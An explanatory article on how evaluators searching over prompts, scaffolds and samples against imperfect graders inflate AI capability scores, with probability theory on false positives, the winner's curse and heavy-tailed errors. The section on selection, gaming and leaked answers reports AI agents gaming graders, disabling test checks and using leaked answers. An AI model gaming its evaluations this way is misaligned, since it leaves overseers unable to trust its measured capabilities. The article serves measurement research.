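# Goodhart effects when evaluators search for high scores from an imperfect grader

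## What evaluator search is and how a faulty grader can mislead it

AI evaluations test what an AI system can do. The people who run them usually vary the instructions, the software around the model and the number of attempts, then keep whatever scores best. This is called evaluator search, and it works well as long as the scores are right. When the grader is imperfect, the search selects for the grader's mistakes as well as the model's successes, so the reported result can diverge from what the system really achieves. This is an example of Goodhart's law, an observation from economics that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target.

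Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a language model can work out why a laboratory procedure failed and write a plan that fixes it. No program can check such a plan, and trying each one at the bench would take a biologist months. So the evaluator writes 50 different prompts, collects 20 plans from each, and has a second language model (an LLM judge) accept or reject each of the 1,000 plans. The judge accepts 24% of all the plans. It accepts 14 of the 20 plans from the highest-scoring prompt, and the evaluator reports that the model, properly prompted, succeeds 70% of the time.

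The 70% result alone doesn't show why the winning prompt did best. The prompt may have brought out ability that the other 49 didn't, or it may have happened to produce long, confident plans with numbered steps, which the judge may accept whether or not they would work.

### Why evaluators search at all

A model given a plain question, no tools and one attempt often performs much worse than it would for a patient user. Evaluators call the effort to close this gap elicitation. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, treats elicitation as a safety matter because an evaluator who underestimates a dangerous capability may approve a model that a skilled attacker can use to cause harm. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites estimates that the gains from elicitation are equivalent to multiplying training compute by five to twenty.

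Outside expectations also encourage evaluators to search for high scores. The EU's code of practice for AI companies calls for signatories to use state-of-the-art elicitation that matches what misusers could achieve. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares company practice with that code, records flexible token limits in cyber evaluations and "pass@5" results in weapons-related ones, where a task counts as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. Under guidelines from ARC Evals, now called METR, evaluators who have several versions of a model or its software should use whichever performs best.

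The best argument for evaluators to search is that attackers do too. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which a grader scores an attack as having obtained compliance. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) warn in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, that a rate based on single attempts can understate how exposed a model is to repeated attempts. For example, if each attempt independently has a 1% chance of working, a hundred attempts have about a 63% chance of producing at least one success.

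The same arithmetic applies to the grader's errors. If the grader wrongly accepts one failure in a hundred, then a hundred failed attempts have about a 63% chance of producing at least one false success.

### What evaluators vary, and what does the grading

Prompts are the easiest thing to vary. An evaluator can reword the task, add worked examples, or tell the model to plan before it answers. Changing the scaffold takes more work. A scaffold is the code, tools and instructions around a model that let it act as an agent, for instance by running commands, reading the results and trying again. Drawing more samples takes no ingenuity, because a language model gives a different output each time. In best-of-N, the evaluator draws N samples and keeps the one that the grader scores highest. Ten prompts on five scaffolds with twenty samples each make 1,000 candidates, so reporting only "best of 20"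 leaves out most of the search.

A grader assigns the score, and each common type fails in its own way. Automatic tests check a program's output or the state of a computer, and pass anything that satisfies the check, including a program with the expected answers hard-coded. Safety classifiers sort text into harmful and harmless, and can flag a reply for its alarming vocabulary even when its instructions wouldn't help anyone do harm. LLM judges score an output against written criteria. Ulurmak and Kurban list wordiness and style that outweighs substance among the symptoms to look for. Reward models are networks trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes how one could learn to treat length as a sign of quality, because informative answers tend to be long.

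A false positive occurs when a grader accepts an output it should have rejected. For example, in WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, an agent had to work out how long a route takes and answered "45 + 8 minutes". The benchmark marked this correct, but *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* points out that the right answer was 63 minutes. A false negative occurs when a grader rejects an output that succeeds.

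If biologists eventually checked all 1,000 laboratory plans, their verdict would stand for true success, the outcome the evaluator set out to measure. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | All 50 prompts | Best prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Plans | 1,000 | 20 |
| Real successes, accepted | 160 | 6 |
| Real successes, rejected (false negatives) | 40 | 1 |
| Real failures, accepted (false positives) | 80 | 8 |
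| Real failures, rejected | 720 | 5 |
| Measured success | 24% | 70% |
| True success | 20% | 35% |
| Precision | 67% | 43% |
| Recall | 80% | 86% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 62% |

Precision is the share of accepted outputs that are real successes. Recall is the share of real successes that the grader accepts, and the false positive rate is the share of real failures that it accepts. Inflation means that measured success is higher than true success, as it is in both columns. Deflation means that it is lower. If the judge had rejected all 80 of those bad plans but still missed the 40 good ones, measured success over all prompts would have been 16%, below the true 20%. The two kinds of error can also cancel out. If a judge accepted 40 bad plans and rejected 40 good ones, measured success would be exactly 20%, even though 80 plans were misgraded.

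The right-hand column shows the problem: the evaluator reported 70% success under the best prompt, but true success was 35%. The search still helped, since the average true success was 20%, though with only 20 plans some of that gain may be luck. Checking the judge beforehand on a random sample of plans would not have helped much, because it would have shown a false positive rate of around 10%, which is accurate across all the plans but far too low for the one prompt that ends up in the report.

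### Goodhart's law and its four variants

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote, about British monetary policy, that a pattern found in past data tends to break down once somebody uses it "for control purposes." People now apply Goodhart's law to almost any bad incentive. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect more narrowly, as what occurs when optimization makes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy (the measure that stands in for the goal) collapse. The paper's simplest model is an evaluator search in which someone who cannot observe the goal keeps everything that scores above a cutoff on the proxy. The paper distinguishes four mechanisms.

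In *regressional* Goodhart, selecting for a high score selects for noise as well as for the goal. If an LLM judge gives the same plan a 6 on one reading and an 8 on the next, then the top scorer out of 50 is probably a decent plan that also got a generous reading. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they act in, gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. According to Manheim and Garrabrant, this effect occurs with every inexact measure. It is the mildest of the four types, because the top scorer is still a sensible pick and an evaluator who knows how noisy the judge is can lower the score to correct for it.

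*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection reaches outputs unlike those on which the proxy proved reliable. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and adds that the extremal kind is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. First, the proxy may be a simplification that was accurate enough in the ordinary range. For example, a judge that matched experts' scores on a few hundred typical answers may be wrong about the strangest of 10,000. Second, the relationship between the proxy and the goal may itself change past some point. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low above its design limit. A similar failure in evaluation would be a judge that can read only a limited number of pages and gives full marks to a plan with a fatal error on a later page.

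*Causal* Goodhart requires an intervention. Suppose long answers are better on average because informative answers run long. An evaluator who notices the correlation and adds "write at least 2,000 words" to the prompt will get longer answers and higher scores, but no more information. Papers differ on whether selection alone can count as causal Goodhart. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* applies the label even when someone only selects among answers using a reward model that has learned to use length, and predicts that the result will look much like regressional Goodhart. Manheim and Garrabrant would classify selection alone as regressional or extremal, and reserve "causal" for cases where someone acts on the system. Their distinction is more useful for evaluators, I suspect because it separates drawing more samples, which is only selection, from rewriting a prompt or a scaffold,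 which is an intervention.

*Adversarial* Goodhart involves a second agent with its own goals. One version is the cobra effect, named after a (possibly apocryphal) bounty on cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model of it, the agent changes something that the metric's designer had treated as fixed. A coding agent that disables the checks in a test file closely fits that description. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* set this variant aside because the models in its experiments were too weak for such strategies, and warned that its results might no longer hold once models were capable of them. Models now are capable of them. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model the institute tested for cheating attempted it at least some of the time.

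Ulurmak and Kurban rightly advise against naming the variant of Goodhart effect from an odd score alone. If the highest-scoring output is wordy, the cause could be noise, a judge used outside the range where it is reliable, or a prompt that asked for length, and only evidence about the mechanism can show which.

### Selection, gaming and leaked answers

A false high score can come from the evaluator's own selection, from the tested model's behaviour, or from answers that should not have been available. Discussions of "cheating on benchmarks" tend to treat these as one problem, but they need different remedies.

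Maia Hamin and Benjamin Edelman of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, used an AI tool to search the centre's past logs. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* sorts the cheating they found into two categories. The first, grader gaming, exploits a gap in the automated scoring to earn a high score without doing the intended task. For example, on an internal benchmark where agents had to exploit a known software vulnerability, some instead crashed the server with a flood of traffic, and the scoring counted that as a success. The second, solution contamination, is access to information that improperly gives away the answer, such as an online walkthrough of a hacking challenge or a later version of the code that the agent is supposed to repair.

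Neither category requires intent on the model's part. According to background notes from NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, a violation of the evaluator's intent is what counts for measurement purposes. AISI likewise uses the word "cheating" without implying deception.

Leaked answers need a different remedy from gaming. When an agent copies the correct fix from the project's future history, the grader is right to accept it, and a stricter grader would accept it too. But the correct output doesn't show that the agent could have produced it unaided. To catch this, somebody has to read the transcript or cut off the source of the leak. Scale AI, a company that also evaluates models, blocked access to Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks. NIST reports that this lowered performance by about 15%.

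Selection by the evaluator can produce a misleading score even when nobody misbehaves. All 20 plans under the winning laboratory prompt may be honest attempts, in which case a reviewer who reads the transcripts for cheating will find none. The error comes from the judge's leniency toward one style of plan and the evaluator's decision to keep the prompt that produced it. AISI reviews transcripts by hand for all the capability evaluations it publishes, which is a good defence against gaming and leaks but a weak one against this kind of error.

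Cheating by agents distorts scores more when the evaluator also searches for the best configuration. Hamin and Edelman found that cheating accounted for the success in 0.3% of logs on the hacking benchmark Cybench, in 0.1% (leaks) and 0.2% (gaming) on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and in 4.8% on the internal vulnerability benchmark. These rates are lower bounds, and they are averages over logs, while a searching evaluator keeps the highest-scoring of many configurations. If two scaffolds are equally good and one lets the agent find answers online, that one scores higher, and the search keeps it because of the leak. A prompt that happens to provoke more tampering with tests has the same advantage.

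A public leaderboard is a search of this kind conducted by many people. Terminal-Bench 2.0, for example, tests agents on work at a computer's command line. In *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, Stein, Brown and colleagues examined 364 recorded runs from the top submission, which reported a pass rate of 81.8%. Its scaffold had been feeding the model answers through an instruction file, and on two tasks the file clearly contained the exact answers that the benchmark graded. When Stein and colleagues replaced the results of runs that referred to the file with those of the next-best submission using the same model, the pass rate fell to 71.7% and the submission dropped from first place to fourteenth. The lower figure is an estimate of what a clean scaffold would have scored, since nobody reran the tasks without the file. Still, an evaluator who chose the leaderboard's top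 scaffold as the best available elicitation would have chosen one that gave the model answers.

### Why a study needs a gold standard

A score that rises under heavier search may reflect good elicitation or the grader's accumulating mistakes, and the scores alone cannot show which. Ulurmak and Kurban state that a study must measure both a proxy and its target to show that they have diverged. The gold standard is the better, more expensive measure that stands in for true success, which in the laboratory example was the biologists.

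Measuring how far a grader misleads a search requires a standard for the true values, and each kind of evidence supplies one differently. Probability theory assumes the true values and derives how selection affects them, so its predictions are only as good as its assumptions about the grader's errors. Controlled experiments treat a stronger scorer's scores as the truth, which lets researchers push the search very far but makes the setting less realistic. Studies in which people relabel the outputs a search has kept address the real question more directly, but labels are expensive, and relabeling only accepted outputs can give an estimate of precision but no information about the successes the grader rejected. Records of actual evaluations are highly realistic but often have no gold standard beyond a reviewer's reading of some transcripts.

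The gold standard's errors must also be independent of the grader's. Ulurmak and Kurban say that the gold standard must not be a mere transformation of the proxy, and the easiest way to break that rule is to check one LLM judge with another. If both give extra credit for length, their agreement about the long plans will look like confirmation.

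## What probability theory predicts when a search selects on an imperfect score

An evaluator who knows how often a grader errs can calculate the effect of a longer search with simple algebra. Nobody knows those error rates exactly, and real graders often violate the assumptions behind the predictions. But the algebra still shows what to measure, which is precision on the task at hand for a grader that accepts or rejects, and the behavior of the largest and rarest errors for a grader that ranks.

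### Graders that accept or reject

Suppose each sample is a real success with probability p. The grader accepts a share t of real successes (its recall) and a share f of real failures (its false positive rate). A sample is a real success and is accepted with probability a = tp, and the overall probability that the grader accepts a sample is s = a + f(1 − p).

Now let the evaluator draw samples one at a time, submit the first one that the grader accepts, and give up after N. For the k-th sample to be the submitted one and also right, the grader must reject the k − 1 samples before it, so the probability is (1 − s)^(k−1) × a. Adding this up for k from 1 to N gives

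P(the submitted output is right) = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves the same formula for an evaluator who draws all N samples and submits one of the accepted ones at random. The two procedures are equivalent because picking an accepted sample at random is the same as shuffling the samples and taking the first accepted one.

The second factor, the chance that the grader accepts at least one output, approaches 1 as N grows. The first factor, a/s, is the grader's precision on this task. More sampling doesn't change it, so it limits how often the submitted output can be right.

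If the model succeeds on 1% of its attempts at a hard task, and the grader has 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate, then a = 0.009, s = 0.0585 and the ceiling is 15.4%.

| Samples | Grader accepts something | Submitted output is right | Coverage | Grader accepts something if p = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9% | 0.9% | 1% | 5% |
| 10 | 45% | 7% | 10% | 40% |
| 100 | 99.8% | 15% | 63% | 99.4% |
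| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 15% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

With 100 samples, the evaluator will almost certainly record a success, but the output that passed will be correct about 15% of the time. The last column shows that the evaluator will record a success 99.4% of the time even if the model cannot do the task at all, so a recorded success at N = 100 is almost no evidence that the model has the ability.

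Whether a false positive rate of 5% is low enough depends on the rate of real successes. To raise the ceiling to 90% on this task, the grader would have to accept only about one failure in a thousand.

Iyengar shows that in a short search, the submitted output is right nearly as often as it would be with a grader that had the same recall but never accepted a failure, and that the shortfall is at most N × f. With ten samples, the output is right 7.0% of the time, compared with 8.6% for the grader that never accepts a failure. With a hundred samples, the figures are 15% and 60%. The measured success rate is too high however many samples are drawn, even just one.

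On a single task, measured success exceeds true success by the same factor at every N (here 6.5). On a suite of tasks, the factor grows with N. Suppose a model solves half the tasks in a suite 50% of the time and can never solve the other half, and the grader is the same as above. With one sample per task, measured success is 26% and true success is 22.5%, so about 86% of recorded successes are real. With 100 samples per task, measured success is 99.7% and true success is 47%. The longer search doubled true success, but it also produced a false success on nearly every impossible task, so the share of recorded successes that are real fell to about 48%.

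### Users who can check and users who cannot

The number an evaluator should report depends on who is assumed to be using the model. Someone looking for a software exploit can run each candidate and see whether it works. The grader passes about six of 100 samples, and testing those six wastes about five trials on false positives. For this user, the evaluator should report the chance that at least one of the passed candidates is real, which is 1 − (1 − a)^N, or 60%. A user who can test all 100 samples needs no grader, so the right figure is coverage, which is 63%.

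A user who can't check outputs has to act on the one they get. A novice whose laboratory plan takes months to try is close to this case. For such users, the relevant figure is 15%, and more samples will not improve it.

The 99.8% figure applies to neither user. Coverage is a cautious measure of a dangerous capability and is sometimes reported for that reason, but this is justified only if the threat model assumes the attacker can recognise success.

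### Ranked scores and the winner's curse

Many graders give a score instead of a verdict, and the evaluator keeps the output that scores highest. The simplest model treats the score as the output's true value plus an independent error. If both follow the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1, the score has a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41. The highest of 100 standard normal draws averages 2.51, so the highest score among 100 outputs averages 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.5. True value and error vary equally, so each contributes half of a given score on average, and that output's true value averages about 1.8.

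| Samples | Winning score | Winner's true value | Best true value in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, explain the name from auctions: the highest bidder is usually someone who overestimated what the item was worth, and so overpays. The grader in this example has no bias at all. Its error on a randomly chosen output averages zero. Its error on the winner of 100 averages 1.8, because outputs with lucky errors are more likely to win. As with the laboratory judge, checking a random sample would miss this. (The same curse applies, usually on a smaller scale, to an evaluator who picks the best of several scaffolds by their average scores.)

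*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* proves that with normal and independent errors, the true value's expected share of the winning score's lead over the average equals its share of the total variance. If the error's variance is a quarter of the true value's, 80% of the winner's lead is expected to be real.

The model also implies that a higher winning score always means a higher expected true value. This kind of noise makes the search less effective but never harmful. When true scores fell in that paper's experiments, its conclusion was that either the errors must break these assumptions or another Goodhart effect was also present.

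### How far a search moves the outputs

Researchers often measure the strength of a search by KL divergence instead of by the number of samples, because the same scale then applies to training as well. KL divergence measures how far the selected outputs have moved from the model's ordinary ones. For best-of-N the usual formula is

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N,

with natural logarithms, in units called nats. To derive it, replace each score by its rank among everything the model might produce, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. An ordinary output is equally likely to have any rank. The best of N has a rank below u only if all N samples do, which has probability u^N, so the winner's rank has density N u^(N−1). KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density over the winners. It equals log N plus (N − 1) times the average of log u, and that average is −1/N.

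A hundred samples come to 3.6 nats and ten thousand to 8.2. Because the scale is logarithmic, a search that draws a very large number of samples can be moderate when measured in nats.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula for best-of-N's KL divergence from the original model, which researchers had treated as exact for years, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. Even if best-of-N picks the higher-scoring output every time, the divergence is only log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. They show that the formula is accurate when N² times the probability of the most likely output is much less than 1, so that the same output is unlikely to turn up twice. This condition usually holds for long essays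 but not for one-word answers.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) establishes the KL formula as an equality only when scores vary continuously, with no ties. An accept-or-reject grader gives every accepted output the same score, so the submitted output is an ordinary accepted one however many samples the evaluator draws. Its KL divergence from the model's usual outputs can't exceed log(1/s), which is 2.8 nats for the grader with the 15% ceiling, whereas the formula would give 3.6 at N = 100 and keep rising. Selecting with a judge whose scores vary from one reading to the next also shifts the outputs less than the formula implies, and selecting with one that scored at random would not shift them at all.

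KL divergence is useful here because, when scores are normally distributed, the winning score grows about as fast as the square root of KL. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) restates the classical fact that the best of N standard normal draws averages at most √(2 log N), and comes close to it for large N, and KL is roughly log N − 1. Mroueh proves more generally that when ordinary scores have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, no method of selection or training can raise the average score by more than σ√(2 KL), where σ measures the spread of the ordinary scores. Returns therefore diminish quickly. In the normal example, going from 10 samples to 100 adds 1.4 points to the winning score, and going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds 0.9.

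### Why large, rare errors decide the outcome

A long search finds outputs with extreme scores, and whether those outputs are good depends on the most likely way to get such a score. Suppose true value and error are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Large values of either become rarer at an accelerating rate, so a score of 10 made of 5 points of true value and 5 of error is about 70 billion times likelier than one made of 10 points of error alone. The highest-scoring outputs therefore have both high true value and large positive error.

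If the error instead exceeds any large number x with probability 1/x³, an error above 10 occurs once in a thousand outputs, while a true value above 5 occurs about three times in ten million. Almost every output that scores above 10 therefore has an ordinary true value and an unusually large error.

A grader's error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two results about an evaluator that keeps only outputs above a score cutoff and raises the cutoff without limit. If the error is independent of true value and heavy-tailed, and true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, the expected true value of the remaining outputs returns to the average for unselected outputs, despite their high scores. If the error is independent of true value and its tail is lighter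 than any exponential, expected true value rises without limit, provided true value has no upper bound. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) likewise proves that the tail of the error determines whether optimizing too hard is useless or harmful.

There is also an intermediate case. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) derives the limits when true value is bounded, as it is when an output is either right or wrong. Suppose a fifth of outputs are right, a right output gets one extra point, and the grader adds an independent error to every score. To reach a given high score, a wrong output needs one more point of error than a right one, so the share of outputs at that score that are right depends on how much rarer the larger error is.

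With normal error, the extra point of error that a wrong output needs to match a right one becomes less likely as the score rises. A right output is 12 times as likely as a wrong one to score 3 and 90 times as likely to score 5, so the winner is eventually almost always right. With Laplace error of scale 1, whose tail shrinks by a constant factor per point, a right output stays 2.7 times as likely as a wrong one to get a given high score. This raises the odds of being right from 1:4 to 2.7:4, and success levels off at about 40%. With heavy-tailed error, right and wrong outputs eventually become about equally likely to get a given high score, and success falls back to 20%.

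Heavy tails also make KL divergence unreliable as a safety limit. Kwa and colleagues prove that when scores are heavy-tailed, a model can reach an arbitrarily high average score at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original model, by producing outputs with enormous scores slightly more often. This result concerns training more than sampling, but in either case a small KL divergence doesn't show that a high score reflects true quality.

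To look for heavy-tailed errors in a real grader, Kwa and colleagues had the reward model Starling 7B score 16,000 outputs from a chat model. The scores looked roughly normal, but scores for sequences of random tokens were harder to classify. This is mild reassurance, because the researchers could observe only the scores and not the errors in them, and 16,000 outputs are too few to rule out a flaw that affects one in a million.

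Gui and colleagues show that if a grader is badly wrong only about its top-scoring share δ of outputs, the flaw can change the expected result of best-of-N by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^N of the full range of true values. If the flaw affects the top one in 10,000 outputs, this limit is 1% at N = 100 and 63% at N = 10,000. In their simulations, which ran up to N = 512, true value rose and then clearly fell when the grader had very heavy tails. With a milder heavy tail, it only rose, although theory guarantees that it must eventually fall. A test with a few hundred samples therefore cannot certify a grader for a search with a hundred thousand.

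### When errors depend on quality

The reassuring results about light tails all assume that the error is independent of the true value. Kwa and colleagues say that real reward models seem to violate this assumption, and they think this explains why optimizing against light-tailed reward models still makes outputs worse in experiments.

Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which the grader is perfectly accurate about very good and very bad outputs but noisy about middling ones. True value is standard normal. Outputs within one point of the average get a normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and all others get no error. The grader is unbiased at every level of quality, and its errors have light tails. But a score of 8 is far more likely to come from a middling output with a big error than from an output worth 8. Kwa and colleagues say the winner's true value approaches 0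 as its score rises, but the limit should be 1, because better middling outputs need smaller errors to reach a high score. Either way, the gain in true value is bounded, whereas it would grow without limit if the error were independent of true value.

Gui and colleagues prove the general rule for normal errors: as N grows, the winner's true value converges to whichever level of quality has the noisiest scores. If bad outputs have the noisiest scores, a long search does worse than picking an output at random. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) also drops the independence assumption. It finds that a heavy-tailed error can then drive the expected value of the goal to zero, and does so faster when the tail is somewhat lighter but still heavy. With a light-tailed error, the expected value still rises without limit in its model.

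It isn't hard to imagine an LLM judge with this problem. Sound laboratory plans may resemble each other and get similar marks, while unsound ones range from obvious nonsense to very persuasive nonsense. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyse this situation as a contest between the best-scoring right answer and the best-scoring wrong one. Let right answers have average score μc and standard deviation σc, and wrong answers μw and σw, all normal. If μc > μw but σw > σc, then success first rises with N and later falls towards zero. In a small sample the higher average wins, and in a large one the wider spread does. The wrong answers catch up at around

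N* = exp((μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²)).

If the averages differ by 2 points, N* is about 3,000 when the spreads differ by 0.5 and about 270,000 when they differ by 0.4. Nobody measures the spread of a judge's scores precisely enough to rely on such a number, and the formula is a first approximation that leaves out how rare right answers are. It is more useful as a warning that a grader can seem safe for a long time before it fails.

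The usual test of a reward model is how often it gives the better of two answers the higher score. Yano and colleagues show that this accuracy determines only whether going from one sample to two helps. It is weak evidence about how a search with thousands of samples will perform. One of the graders that failed in Gui and colleagues' simulations ranked about 83% of pairs correctly.

### Limits set by the grader's training data

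A reward model learns from a finite number of human comparisons, which also limits how much a search can gain from it. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove that if a grader is built from M comparisons and the search is limited to K nats of KL divergence, the gain in true value grows no faster than the square root of the smaller of log M and K.

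In their model there is a large stock of possible responses, whose true values are independent and normal with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction q of them relevant. The exact bound is

gain ≤ σ√(2 min(K, log(1 + 2qM))).

One half of the proof bounds the gain in true value in terms of K. It starts with a policy that chooses responses without any information about their value, so the value of its choice is normally distributed. By a standard inequality, moving K nats from this policy can raise the average value by at most K/r + rσ²/2 for every positive r. Minimizing this bound over r gives σ√(2K), which is the same square-root law applied to true value.

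For the M half, M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. The data contain no information about the other responses, so choosing one of them gains nothing on average. The best possible choice is therefore the best relevant response among those compared. At most about 2qM of the compared responses are relevant, and the best of that many normal draws averages no more than σ√(2 log(1 + 2qM)).

The paper also includes a constructed dataset and grader that come within a constant factor of the bound, so the bound can't be improved much. The bound holds for noisy human labels as well as perfect ones.

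The two limits meet at K ≈ log(2qM). Since best-of-N uses roughly log N − 1 nats, the largest search worth running grows in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons. The maximum gain grows much more slowly, and would not quite double if the number of relevant comparisons rose from a thousand to a trillion.

The model is pessimistic in assuming that comparing two responses gives no information about a third. A real reward model generalises from its training data, which the fraction q represents only crudely. The theorem also limits gains without predicting losses, so a search that goes past the limit may level off or get worse.

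### Three shapes of true success

Iyengar gives a result that covers most of these cases. As N grows, the chance that the top-scoring output is right converges to the precision at the top of the score range. For a judge that gives whole marks out of ten, this is the share of tens that are real successes. For a pass-or-fail grader, the top mark is "accept", so the limit is again the ceiling a/s. Finer scores help only if the highest ones are more reliable than the average acceptance, which is not guaranteed.

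On the way to that limit, true success can take three shapes.

The winner's true value can keep rising as the search continues, while staying below its score. In the normal example, the gap is always half the score. The gap can also stay a fixed size. If true value has an exponential tail (falling by a factor of 2.7 per point) and the error is standard normal, high-scoring winners are overrated by about one point, however long the search. In these cases the search still finds better candidates, and only the reported score needs correcting.

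True success can also level off while measured success keeps rising. This happens with a pass-or-fail grader at fixed error rates, with Laplace errors when true value is bounded, and possibly when a search exhausts a reward model's training data. In these cases, extra samples cost money and inflate the reported success without making the output worse.

As the search gets larger, the true quality of the selected output can also rise and then fall. This can happen when the grader's errors are heavy-tailed or when the scores of failures vary more than those of successes. In these cases, the evaluator who searches hardest gets a higher score but a worse output than one who searches less.

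An evaluator can't tell these apart from the scores, because the winning score never goes down when the search gets longer.

True value under best-of-N can also change direction more than once as N grows. Khalaf and colleagues' theorem that it has at most one turning point is too strong. Gui and colleagues prove a more careful version, in which the curve has at most as many turns as the relationship between score rank and true value. Suppose outputs that score between the top 10% and the top 1%, or in the top 0.01%, are right, and all others are wrong. The success rate is then 9% with one sample, 70% with 20, 6% with 500 and 99% with 50,000. This grader is contrived, but it shows why an evaluator shouldn't assume that a falling curve will keep falling or that it has only one peak.

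### What breaks the assumptions

The success formula assumes that samples for the same task are independent, both in whether they are right and in whether the grader errs on them. But language models often repeat the same answer across samples. If a model gives the same wrong answer in 80 of 100 samples and the grader scores that answer the same way each time, those 80 samples give the grader only one chance to err.

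The predictions depend heavily on whether the grader's errors are independent. If they are, and the false positive rate is 5%, 100 samples from a model that can't do the task produce at least one false success 99.4% of the time. But a 5% average could also mean that the grader accepts every failure on one task in twenty and no failures on the others. Then 100 samples produce a false success on 5% of tasks, the same as one sample would. Without independence, an average rate of f implies only that the chance of a false success in N samples is between f and N × f. An evaluator therefore needs the error rate for each task, since the average alone is compatible with almost any amount of score inflation.

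The average rate of real successes is similarly a poor guide to how many problems a model will solve with repeated attempts. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, solves problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, the model would solve 96% of them at least once in ten attempts. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves about a third of the problems.

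Taking a majority vote over repeated readings by the same judge may not help either. The vote would remove mistakes that were independent from one reading to the next, but a judge accepts some wrong answers most of the time. In an example of Iyengar's, 40% of answers are right, and the judge accepts the same 90% of them on every reading. Of the wrong answers, 60% are each accepted on three readings out of four, and the rest on one in twenty. The precision ceiling is 56% with one reading per answer. It falls to 50% with a majority vote over very many readings, because the vote always accepts the wrong answers that a single reading usually accepts. Voting raises the ceiling only if it multiplies the acceptance rate of right answers by a larger factor than that of wrong answers.

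The other main assumption is that error rates are fixed, and an evaluator's search is likely to violate it. Drawing more samples from one prompt does not change p, t or f. Changing the prompt or the scaffold may change all three, as the winning prompt did for the laboratory plans. Replacing the model can change them too, and Iyengar finds that stronger models' wrong programs pass fixed test suites more often. An evaluator who measures f on one configuration and applies the formula to another will calculate the wrong ceiling. If the search has favoured configurations that fool the grader, the true ceiling is lower than the calculated one.

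The theory fits even less well when a search learns from its own scores. When an evaluator reads the judge's comments and rewrites the prompt, or an automated attack keeps its best attempts and varies them, each new sample depends on how the grader treated the earlier ones. The samples are no longer independent, so the best-of-N formula for KL divergence doesn't apply. The search can also reach flaws that random sampling would almost never find, so the number of samples understates how hard the search tests the grader.

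## Experiments that compare graded success with true success as sampling grows

In theory, a longer search against a faulty grader can keep improving the selected output, stop improving it, or make it worse. To find out which happens with a real grader, researchers select the output it scores highest among N samples, repeat this for many values of N, and score the selected outputs with a better measure. Tracing one curve of these scores against N can take thousands of them, so the experiments mostly use problems with a better measure that is easy to run at that scale, such as a larger reward model or a longer set of software tests.

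### A large reward model as the gold standard

The standard design comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI. Collecting enough measurements from human labellers would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) instead. This "gold" model compared 100,000 pairs of answers to ordinary written instructions. The researchers used nine-tenths of these comparisons to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and kept the rest for testing. A language model then wrote many answers to each prompt, and the researchers selected the one a proxy scored highest and scored it with the gold model.

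As N grew, the winner's proxy score kept rising, while its gold score first rose and later fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score over an ordinary answer closely fits

gain = d(α − βd) for best-of-N, and

gain = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where reinforcement learning means using the proxy's scores to train the model instead of to choose among its outputs. The researchers settled on the best-of-N formula when they had data only up to N = 1,000. It then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

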